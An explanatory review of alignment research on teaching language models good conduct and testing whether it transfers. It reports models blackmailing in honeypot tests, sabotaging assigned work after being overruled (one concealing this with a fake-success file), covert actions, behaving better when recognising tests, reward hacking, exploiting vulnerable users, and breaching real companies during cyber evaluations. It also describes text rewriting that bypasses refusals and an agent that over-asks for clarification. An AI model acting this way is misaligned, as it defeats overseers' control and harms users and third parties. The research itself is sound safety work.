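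Good examples can also teach a model more when the prompt instructs it to behave badly. Inoculation prompting pairs a request for bad behaviour with bad replies, whereas Kutasov and colleagues paired an instruction to stop at nothing with very well-behaved replies. They report that this reduced misconduct more, because the instruction makes misconduct more likely and the model has to learn to behave well despite it.

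Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios very similar to the test, so their scores on it are weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the test.

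### Advising people who face a dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for training data that differed more from the test. In their *difficult advice* dataset, the user faces the dilemma and could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model gives advice but takes no actions.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid says that attackers are moving faster than staff can authorise countermeasures. Automated defences are currently allowed to affect up to 10% of the network without approval, and the architect asks whether to raise this limit to 20% or 25%. The reply suggests letting automated systems take small, reversible steps immediately while people approve anything that could seriously disrupt service. It does not recommend a percentage, but asks whether the company could speed up approvals instead of raising the limit.

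Training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved the honeypot scores as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like data. The model trained on advice also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. The second result matters more because it is harder to explain by similarity between the training data and the test.

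The researchers built the dataset in six steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution into sections.
2. Invent a difficult situation to which a section applies.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review the message and rewrite it, for example to make it sound more like a real person.
5. Generate a reply, with an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show the conversation and the relevant section to Claude, and have it rewrite the reply to match the section as closely as possible.

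Leaving out the fourth step raised the misconduct rate to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out the sixth raised it to 19%, close to the 22% of the model without this training. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depends on what the replies contain, and having the user face the dilemma is not enough on its own.

The table gives the main figures from Kutasov and colleagues, in per cent. The figures in the last row cover only blackmail and come from a different set of experiments, so they are not comparable with the others.

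| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct only | 30 million | 22 | 15 |
| Test-like scenarios, with reasons | 30 million | 22 | 3 |
| Test-like scenarios, with reasons | 85 million | 22 | about 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 22 | about 1 |
| Advice to users, replies not rewritten | not reported | 22 | 19 |
| Constitution documents and stories | not reported | 65 | 19 |

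### Documents about the constitution and stories about AI

Kutasov and colleagues also wanted to teach a model the content of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), instead of only training it to imitate replies that conform to the constitution. They used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which continues pretraining on texts that a language model has written. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divided these into several thousand subtypes, then wrote and revised documents of each kind. Some of the documents were neutral about the constitution or critical of it, as real discussion would be.

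To see whether the format mattered, the researchers converted each set of documents into chats in which a user asked about the assistant's values and the assistant replied with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the chats and invented fewer details about it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents, and that chats on an unfamiliar subject might teach it that the assistant makes things up.

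Kutasov and colleagues also added fiction to the training data. In an early experiment, 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that follow the constitution significantly reduced misconduct, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. A later set of about 12,000 stories described the AI characters' thoughts as well as their actions, and showed them setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers do not know whether the psychological themes were necessary, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI systems would have worked as well.

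Training on a large set of documents that emphasised such stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling when the dataset reached 350 million tokens. Documents are thus much less efficient than advice at lowering this score. However, the constitution does not directly mention the test scenarios, and the stories did not target them, so the improvement cannot come from practice on similar cases.

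A model could learn to recite a constitution without following it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also tended to give better answers about values and to blackmail less. This correlation is encouraging, but the models were trained on different amounts and types of documents, and either difference might have improved recall and conduct separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, a gap that persisted even in Opus 4.5.

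The researchers then tested whether reinforcement learning would undo the improvement. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had received only generic fine-tuning. The other three had also trained on constitution documents, and two of these had then trained on high-quality chats about harmlessness or the model's values. All four went through the same reinforcement learning in harmlessness environments, and the versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout.

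### Unused tools and longer instructions

Anthropic's last intervention changed the reinforcement-learning environments, most of which had consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt, with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues kept the user's messages but added tool descriptions and more complex system prompts, some of which described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help. The model never needed the tools, and a human user was always present, so the environments still differed greatly from the honeypot tests.

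When the researchers mixed these environments with the original ones, honeypot scores improved slightly faster during training, a gain they call small but significant. The result suggests that a model's good behavior can depend partly on the input looking like a plain chat, and that listing tools helps weaken this dependence even when the tools go unused. But the researchers added the tools and the new system prompts together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

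Developers could also take training situations from records of real use, which would be somewhat less artificial than invented ones. The documented example uses such records only for testing. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a collection of anonymized ChatGPT conversations that reliably lead models to reply deceptively. The researchers have a new model write the next turn, then use another model to check the new model's reasoning for deception. Training on the same conversations would spoil a rare realistic test, just as training on honeypots spoiled the blackmail test, so a developer would have to reserve some kinds of conversation for testing.

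### Teaching the specification before the behaviour

Li and colleagues studied the combination of documents and demonstrations more systematically. A *model spec* is a document like Anthropic's constitution. Their method, *model spec midtraining*, inserts a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning:

1. Pretrain the model as usual.
2. Continue training on a varied collection of synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.
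3. Fine-tune the model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

The middle stage can affect how a model generalizes from fine-tuning. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences were consistent with a liking for either affordable things or American things. Before fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

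The fine-tuning data were identical, so the difference must come from the documents. In CoinRun, a few extra levels could determine which goal an agent learned when several fit the training data, and here an explanation did the same. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese preferences generalised less well, so the demonstrations also contributed.

For the agentic-misalignment test, the researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation and protecting goals. It explained, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single-turn chats without tools. With both stages, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, averaged over four training runs. Neither stage alone reduced misconduct nearly as much. Fine-tuning on replies with written reasoning, a version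 of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

The test's format was new to these models, but the spec had already covered the motives that the test is designed to provoke. The experiment is therefore good evidence that principles learned from documents and chats can govern an agent's actions, but weaker evidence that they would do so in situations the spec's writers had not anticipated.

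The advantage of midtraining also depends on how much fine-tuning follows. Li and colleagues varied fine-tuning from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the midtraining documents at 41 million tokens. With midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a given score. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the examples contained no written reasoning and about 10 times fewer when they did. With the most examples and written reasoning, however, fine-tuning alone did just as well, and both approaches brought Qwen3's misconduct close to zero. A harder test would be needed to show whether any difference remained.

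### Attempts at other companies

OpenAI obtained a largely negative result from related training. It trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems choose the aligned action. It trained a second copy on documents in which the systems choose the misaligned action, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

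On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained without documents. On tests of agents, the models did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment problems may have made the models more attentive to the subject, regardless of what the AI in the story did. On the blackmail test, however, the copy trained on aligned documents did better than the one trained on misaligned documents. This fits Anthropic's finding, but it also suggests that training on stories about AI may change results on this test more easily than on others.

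Several differences could explain why the two companies reached different conclusions. OpenAI's documents all described similar choices, whereas Anthropic's covered a constitution from many angles. OpenAI also didn't add demonstrations of good conduct, which Li and colleagues found were necessary for most of the gain. After training on the documents, OpenAI trained for skills, while Anthropic tested persistence with reinforcement learning for harmlessness. OpenAI's experiment is the more demanding test of persistence, because developers now train models extensively for skills.

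A team at Google DeepMind had more success when it adapted both Anthropic methods to Gemini 3 Flash, using documents about a list of desirable traits and single-turn chats that displayed them. Each of the four alignment tests differed from the chats in at least one important way. In one test, a simulated therapy client pressed the model over many turns to confirm a delusion, and in another, an agent faced pressure to break a rule to meet a performance target. The chats improved results on all four tests, by mild to significant amounts, and the documents improved results on most of them. General helpfulness ratings and coding scores stayed mostly flat.

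To teach the model when to take initiative, the team wrote examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even of "What is 1+1?", because the data had never shown when this was unnecessary. Training on documents was also difficult and often damaged the model's skills. Such damage can look like better alignment, because an agent that has forgotten how to call tools cannot misuse them. The team reduced the problem by training on the documents before any chat training and by mixing the trait examples with ordinary fine-tuning data.

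It also found that early versions could list the traits when asked about important values but did not yet reliably show them in conversation, so testing whether a model knows its constitution cannot replace testing its behavior.

### Reasons, quality or variety

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons, data quality and data diversity all matter, but their comparisons often change more than one of these at a time. The instructions that led Sonnet 4 to discuss ethics may also have made its replies more careful in other ways. The final rewriting of the advice improved the replies' quality by bringing them closer to the constitution, but it probably also changed the reasons they gave. The content of the replies therefore explains the drop from 19% to 1%, but these comparisons don't show which part of the content was responsible.

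Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reasons. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added more detailed subrules to match the length of the version with explanations. The amounts of midtraining and fine-tuning data were the same for all three. Both longer specs reduced misconduct, which suggests that reasons were not the only thing that mattered.

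Explanations did reduce one kind of failure more than subrules did, where a model reinterpreted its own rules to justify a harmful action. It happened in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5 after training on the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. A model that knows a rule's purpose has less room to twist its wording. The evidence thus supports a specific benefit from giving reasons, in addition to the benefit of describing the intended behaviour in more detail.

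Variety is harder to assess because it can mean either distance from the test or differences among the training examples. Three million tokens of advice were further from the test than 85 million tokens of honeypots, but not necessarily more varied. Their success shows that training data need not resemble the test. The experiment with unused tools varied the environments directly and had a small effect. Google DeepMind's team looked for repeated patterns in its data and retrained the model without the examples that contained them. Removing replies that opened by validating the user's emotions affected the model's style, reducing such openings from 26% to 20%, but did not change its alignment score, which measured how often it confirmed delusions.

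A cleaner experiment would draw on the same set of scenarios throughout and keep replies equal in length, while varying whether the replies include reasons, whether they are rewritten, and how many types of situation they cover. It would then compare the models on types of situation that were in none of the datasets.

The choice of principles matters too. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, wrote four constitutions for a small Mistral model. Three followed major ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes; deontology, which sets duties that hold whatever the outcome; and virtue ethics, which stresses good character. The fourth told the model to serve and obey humans. For each constitution, another model criticised unsafe replies and rewrote them to follow it. The researchers then trained the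 Mistral model on 500 of the rewritten replies and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

Before this training, more than 90% of the model's replies to harmful requests were unsafe. The researchers trained some versions on a single kind of harm, either harassment or illegal acts, after removing examples that overlapped with certain other categories. Even the worst of these versions gave unsafe replies about 56 percentage points less often across many kinds of harm. Good conduct spread from a narrow set of examples, which is the reverse of emergent misalignment.

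The best constitution depended on the training data. Virtue ethics produced the safest model when the examples covered all kinds of harm, but consequentialism did when they covered only harassment. A developer who compared constitutions only on situations like those in training could choose one that does worse elsewhere. The models also tended to endorse statements typical of the theory they were trained on, which shows that they had learned more than a general habit of refusing. All these tests took place in chats with one small model. They show that principles learned on one subject can carry over to others, but not that they carry over from conversations to actions.

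### Whether the training survives

Even principles that do carry over help only if later training leaves them in place. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used documents to teach compassion to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the benefit disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports a more hopeful result for agents. Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously. In one, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much.

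Four open models, all with safety training from their developers, scored between 1.39 and 1.74 out of 3 for safety before further training. The Qwen model, for instance, guessed a patient's new dose and changed the record. These results from outside Anthropic support the company's diagnosis, since safety training that worked in chats had not taught the models to check before acting. After Plaut trained the Qwen model for safety, it asked the user for the dose.

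Plaut then trained the safer models for helpfulness alone and measured how much of the safety gain remained:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Here S is the safety score after each kind of training. If safety training alone gave a score of 2.5, helpfulness training alone gave 1.5, and safety training followed by helpfulness training gave 2.34, persistence would be 0.84. Plaut found an average persistence of 0.84, meaning that 84% of the safety gain survived helpfulness training. In the opposite order, almost none of the helpfulness gain survived safety training.

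Plaut acknowledges that the asymmetry may instead have arisen because the helpfulness training was weak. That training was also much milder than the reinforcement learning that companies apply to their models. The test tasks were not used in training, but they came from the same benchmark, so the study measures persistence better than transfer to new kinds of work.

Across all the training orders, safer models were less helpful, and differences in one score accounted for 77% of the variation in the other. Training on both goals at once did not remove this trade-off, although the data included agents that did well on both by gathering information before acting. Kutasov and colleagues do not describe such a trade-off, but they report mainly on misconduct.

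Later reinforcement learning can do more harm when its rewards favour misconduct. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 open models with rewards from simulated users. Half of the users gave high ratings to short-sighted advice that would harm them. One, an aspiring fashion model, wanted approval for taking up smoking to stay thin. A safe reply could also earn a high rating, for example through its tone, so a model did not have to do harm to be rewarded.

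The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than others. When the models played a life coach and the prompt stated the user's weaknesses, larger models did less harm (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm). When the models were general assistants and had to infer from the user's writing what would please them, larger models did more harm (0.81). Larger models also did more harm on political questions, where the harm consisted of echoing the user's views (0.72). In further experiments, the researchers traced the reversal to features such as the assigned role and how openly the prompt revealed the user's weakness.

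The protection that safety training provides therefore varies. Larger models seem to be better at finding safe ways to earn a reward in some environments and better at spotting whom to exploit in others. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would misbehave. Eshuijs and colleagues also found that models kept some protection when they learned from their own replies, because training can rarely reinforce harmful replies that a model seldom produces. Training on replies from other sources removed this protection. Adding varied environments, as Anthropic recommends, can thus help or hurt depending on what each environment rewards. Kutasov and colleagues similarly caution that their methods would not stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

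### New failures after a perfect score

Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 0% misconduct rate on the agentic-misalignment tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other situations in which such models misbehave. In one, an agent works for a fictional AI safety project that plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has already objected that this would harm the model's welfare, but the project's leader has overruled it, restricted its right to post messages and scheduled the removal.

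Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13. The newer Opus 4.7 did so in 2 runs and Opus 4.8 in 5. The Claude models always told the team what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and concealed it in 11, for example by replacing a file so that the procedure appeared to succeed but had no effect.

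The Claude models' openness is consistent with Anthropic's documents and advice, but their interventions are not, because the constitution also forbids sabotaging assigned work. In the blackmail test, honesty, concern for others and respect for authority all favour the same action. Here, concern for a model's welfare conflicts with the instructions of the people in charge, and training that encourages ethical reasoning could in principle make a model favour either one. Such training is unlikely to be the whole cause of the interventions, since GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 intervened about as often as Opus 4.5. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by repeatedly testing it on a few models, including Opus 4.5, so the rates show that the failure recurs but not how common it would be in ordinary work.

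## How far aligned behaviour transfers, and how this is tested

In the newer tests by Lynch and colleagues, the agents' skill carried over to an unfamiliar project more reliably than their respect for oversight. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, cite similar findings from reinforcement learning, control theory and work on language-model agents. They argue that part of the gap arises because the safe way to do a task depends on the task in a more complicated way than the unsafe way does, so better training methods alone may not close it.

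### Small changes of task, large changes of behaviour

Suppose a student watches a teacher do some tasks and then has to do others as the teacher would. This is harder when the teacher's behaviour changes sharply from one task to the next. The *Lipschitz constant* measures how sharply it can change:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{V_1 \neq V_2} \frac{\|f(V_1)-f(V_2)\|}{\|V_1-V_2\|}$$

V₁ and V₂ describe two tasks, and f(V) is the teacher's behaviour on task V. If moving a drone's target by 1 metre can change the right motor setting by up to 3 units, the constant is 3.

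Slutzky and colleagues prove a theorem about systems pushed off course by disturbances. A *controller* is a rule that chooses a corrective action based on how far the system has drifted, and the task sets the penalty for drift. The unsafe controller performs best on average under random disturbances, while the safe one performs best under the worst disturbances of a given total size.

A one-dimensional case shows how differently the two respond to a change of task. Let the drift x follow

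$$x_{t+1} = 0.1\,x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad u_t = -k\,x_t, \qquad \text{cost per step} = q\,x_t^2 + u_t^2$$

where w_t is the disturbance, k the strength of the correction and q the task. When q rises from 0 to 0.09, the best k for the unsafe controller rises from 0 to about 0.008. For the safe controller it rises from 0 to 0.1, which is twelve times as far. The unsafe controller can almost ignore the task because only a tenth of any drift survives to the next step. The safe controller has to prepare for a long run of disturbances in the same direction, whose remains add up.

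For systems with more dimensions, the theorem gives a lower bound:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}\ \mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

A describes how much of the drift remains after each step, B describes how strongly actions affect the drift, and R describes how heavily actions are penalised. The factor α is at most 1 and measures how far the extremes of A, B and R coincide. In the example, A is 0.1 and the other quantities are 1, so the theorem guarantees a ratio of at least 1.7, while the true ratio is about 11. If A were 0.2, the guarantee would fall to 0.83, so the safe controller could still be the easier one to learn.

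Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that weakness, but in their simulations the estimated ratio was consistently above one, even for systems that did not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem also does not apply directly to errors on new tasks, for which they rely on experiments.

### Drones and customer records

In one experiment, small neural networks learned from safe "teacher" controllers to fly a simulated four-rotor drone to a target. One teacher avoided 25 cube-shaped no-fly zones, and another handled adversarial gusts with a force of up to a fifth of the drone's weight. The student networks trained on flights to 30 targets, and the researchers then compared their commands with the teachers' on flights to ten other targets.

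In another experiment, Llama 3.2, a language model with 1 billion parameters, imitated a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, that created and updated records in customer-management software. The safe teacher's instructions contained seven rules. For example, it had to warn the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number that did not have ten digits. The student learned from the teacher's actions without access to the rules. It trained on 24 kinds of task and was tested on six others.

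The table gives the students' errors in per cent. For linear control (the setting of the theorem) and the drone, the error is the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action. For customer records, it is the share of the student's actions that differed from the teacher's.

| Setting | Teacher | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
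| Linear control | safe | 0.02 | 40.2 |
| Linear control | ignores safety | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Drone | avoids forbidden cubes | 0.006 | 1.4 |
| Drone | withstands gusts | 0.007 | 1.9 |
| Drone | ignores safety | 0.003 | 0.2 |
| Customer records | safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

On the training tasks, the students copied both kinds of teacher about equally well, so testing only on familiar tasks would have revealed almost none of the difference that appeared on new ones. On new tasks, the drone's error was six to eight times as large with a safe teacher as with the unsafe one. In customer records, moving to new kinds of task added 9.5 percentage points to the error with the safe teacher and 1.2 points with the unsafe one.

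These figures measure how much a system differs from its teacher, not how often it causes accidents. A drone whose commands are 2% off might still avoid every cube, and a wrong click in a customer record doesn't necessarily break a safety rule.

### What imitation leaves open

Slutzky and colleagues tested only imitation, which they list as a limitation. An agent that practises in an environment and earns rewards for avoiding danger can adopt any safe behaviour instead of copying one particular teacher, which could make its problem easier. It would still have to extend its behaviour to tasks it had never practised, so the same difficulty might return, but these experiments cannot show how much.

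The customer-records student also had to work out seven rules from a series of clicks, a disadvantage that developers could remove. A written rule such as "Warn the user before saving personal data" stays the same across tasks, so a model that has learned it has less to extrapolate than one that has learned only from examples of when its teacher sent warnings. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the relation between a task and its safe execution. Written reasons may provide such a representation, which would fit the finding in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on advice to users improved a model's conduct as an agent.

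The experiments are therefore good evidence against relying on more demonstrations of the same few tasks, but much weaker evidence that there is a fixed limit on how well safety can transfer.

### The same request in an unfamiliar form

A test can also keep the task the same and change only the form of the text. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) rewrote prompts with a simple, reversible rule that produced text unlike ordinary language but kept all the information. They converted the models' replies back before scoring them.

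Models could not always read such text at first. GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on every test of usefulness and gave no harmful replies. The researchers therefore taught the models the new form through fine-tuning or examples in the prompt. They then measured usefulness on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and alignment by the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe reply. The table gives results for the fine-tuned models in per cent.

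| Model | Maths, ordinary text | Maths, rewritten | Harmful replies, ordinary text | Harmful replies, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.3 | 64.3 | 3.7 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 54.7 | 55.3 | 18.7 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 67.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.7 | 54.0 | 80.3 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.0 | 88.0 | 13.3 | 74.3 |

Three of the five models kept their mathematical skill but lost most of their tendency to refuse. Qwen lost both, although it kept more of its performance on the other usefulness tests. Mistral complied with most harmful requests even in ordinary text, so its tendency to refuse could not fall much further.

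The fine-tuning itself caused some of the damage. A tenth of the training data in these runs was harmful material in the rewritten form, so the models could have learned to associate this form with harmful replies, much as in conditional misalignment. GPT-4.1 mini also became less safe in ordinary text, where it had given no harmful replies before fine-tuning. Li, Sovrano and colleagues report that the gap can appear after fine-tuning on harmless text alone, but harmful examples often widen it.

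The models that learned from examples in the prompt provide cleaner evidence because their weights did not change. Gemini 3 Flash lost at most 7.3 percentage points on any usefulness test, while its rate of harmful replies rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate of harmful replies rose from zero to 12.0%. The effect varies a lot between models, and each rate comes from only 100 prompts.

One plausible explanation is that a model can answer a mathematics question in any form it can read, but learned to refuse mainly from requests in ordinary language, so its refusals may depend partly on how a request looks. Li, Sovrano and colleagues caution that their conclusions apply to this controlled setting more than to realistic users, who seldom write this way. Still, the result shows that a low rate of harmful replies in one form of text is a poor guide to the rate in another.

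### Designing a test of transfer

A test of transfer has to change something that stayed the same in training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner made several such changes when they tested the methods their teams of AI agents had developed against ten alignment failures.

The smallest change was for power seeking, where the agents' methods were tested on new text-adventure games from the same collection as the games used to develop them. For hallucination, the hidden test used a different dataset, in which the model had to judge whether a summary agreed with its source. For prompt injection, both the material and the type of task changed. The agents had optimised their methods on text prompts, but the hidden test had the model use tools.

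The researchers also used Petri, an auditing tool, to test longer interactions. One language model invents a situation that might provoke a given failure and talks to the tested model for one, three or five turns. A judge then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The selected methods did better than no training for almost every failure and conversation length.

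Chen and colleagues also tested their methods on larger models. For deception, they used a Gemma model 4.5 times as large as the original. Across all ten failures, the ratio ranged from 1.8 for jailbreaks to 4.7 for power seeking, where they moved from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to a Phi model with 14 billion. The improvements held up in every case. However, the researchers trained each larger model afresh, so they tested whether a training method transfers, not whether one model's good behaviour survives in new conditions. They had also used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so the audits are the more independent test.

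When a team optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The same method widened the gap by 11.9% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and closed 2.0% of it on a third. Optimising for a single jailbreak benchmark also favoured methods that made the model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed, so without a test on harmless requests, the wrong methods would have ranked first.

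Methods that scored higher on the benchmark did not always do better in audits. In the three-turn audits, where 1 is the best possible score, the untrained Gemma model scored 7.5 for deception. A method from the middle of the ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the top-ranked method lowered it to 5.7, so much of the problem remained. The top-ranked method reduced the prompt injection score much further, from 8.7 to 2.1. The researchers made this comparison for only two failures.

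Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that many safety benchmarks differ too much from the work agents do. These benchmarks describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model to choose from a list of actions, whereas a working agent receives a stream of messages and files, has to notice which facts matter, and can do anything its tools allow. One of their examples is MACHIAVELLI, the collection of text adventures that served as the hidden test for both power seeking and reward hacking. Success on new games is therefore weak evidence of how an agent with access to a company's email will behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their empirical case as preliminary, but it is supported by the finding that chat training failed to prevent agents from committing blackmail.

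In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agents were optimising the audit score directly, so this experiment had no hidden test comparable to those for the smaller models.

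The methods have not been tested after further reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap, because the methods for the small models took about half an hour of training on one processor, and developers may train a model far longer for coding and other skills. Developers could fill the gap by giving the same reinforcement learning to a model with the alignment training and one without it, then repeating the hidden tests and audits on both.

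### When a model recognises the test

A test with new scenarios, tasks and formats can still mislead if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. The model might then behave well in the test and differently in use, and changing the scenario would reveal this only if the change also removed the clues that it is a test.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI, examined this possibility in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They wanted to reduce *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. *Deliberative alignment* trains a reasoning model to recall written principles and apply them before it acts:

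1. Write the principles. Here they forbade covert actions and strategic deception, and told the model to raise conflicts openly.
2. Show the principles to a model and have it reason about them while it responds to a range of situations.
3. Keep the good responses, delete the principles from the prompts, and fine-tune the model on the result.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a judge that can see the principles scores the model's responses.

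The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 environments, grouped into 26 evaluations that differed substantially from the training situations. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In a separate experiment, they applied the training to a model that had already learned to pursue a hidden goal. The training largely stopped this behaviour, but further attempts to provoke misconduct still succeeded.

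The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test of alignment. To find out whether this mattered, Schoen and colleagues altered the reasoning and let the models continue. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning treated the situation as a test and more common when it did not. They therefore could not rule out that evaluation awareness caused part of the improvement.

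A simple calculation helps to show how large that part could be. Let a be the share of test cases that the model treats as tests. The measured rate of covert actions is then

$$r = a\,r_{\text{test}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{real}}$$

where r_test is the rate in those cases and r_real the rate in the cases that it treats as real. Since r_test cannot be negative, r_real is at most r/(1 − a). With o3's final rate of 0.4%, r_real could be as high as 0.8% if the model treated half the cases as tests, and 4% if it treated nine in ten that way. For awareness to explain the entire fall from 13%, with both rates unchanged by training, the model would have had to treat at least 97% of the cases as tests.

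The training therefore probably also changed behaviour in situations that the model took to be real, but the true rate in use could be several times the measured one. A more exact estimate would require a value for a, and reading the model's reasoning gives only a lower limit for it, because a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them. Test cases that the model mistakes for real ones may also differ from the cases it meets in use.

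Developers can at least avoid making models more likely to recognise tests. When Chen and colleagues trained larger models against ten failures at once, they rejected any method that increased signs of evaluation awareness in the audits. This check also depends on what the judge can see. Tests based on records of real use, such as OpenAI's collection of ChatGPT conversations, give models fewer clues that they are being tested.

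### Breaches during security evaluations

Models can also go wrong by treating a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during evaluations in third-party test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype. The evaluations should have taken place in isolated, fictional settings (Paganini, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, 2026), but bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that a "configuration error" had given the models access to the open internet.

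The breaches are consistent with recent Claude models' perfect scores on the blackmail test, because that test measures a different kind of misconduct. But the breaches show that a perfect score on one kind of misconduct tells us little about other kinds.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, four of them affecting the same organisation. That is about one run in 23,500, so a test with 1,000 runs would have only a 4% chance of containing at least one case. But if most of the runs were properly isolated, the models in them could not have reached a real company, and the rate among models that had the opportunity was much higher.

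It is unclear how far these incidents count as failures of alignment. The people who set up the evaluations made the first mistake, and a model that attacks a target it believes is fictional is following instructions. How it behaves once the target starts to look real is better evidence of its alignment, and Paganini reports that the three models differed on this. The situation resembles the control problem that Slutzky and colleagues analysed, because a small change in the facts requires a safe agent to switch from attacking to stopping, while an agent that ignores safety can carry on as before.

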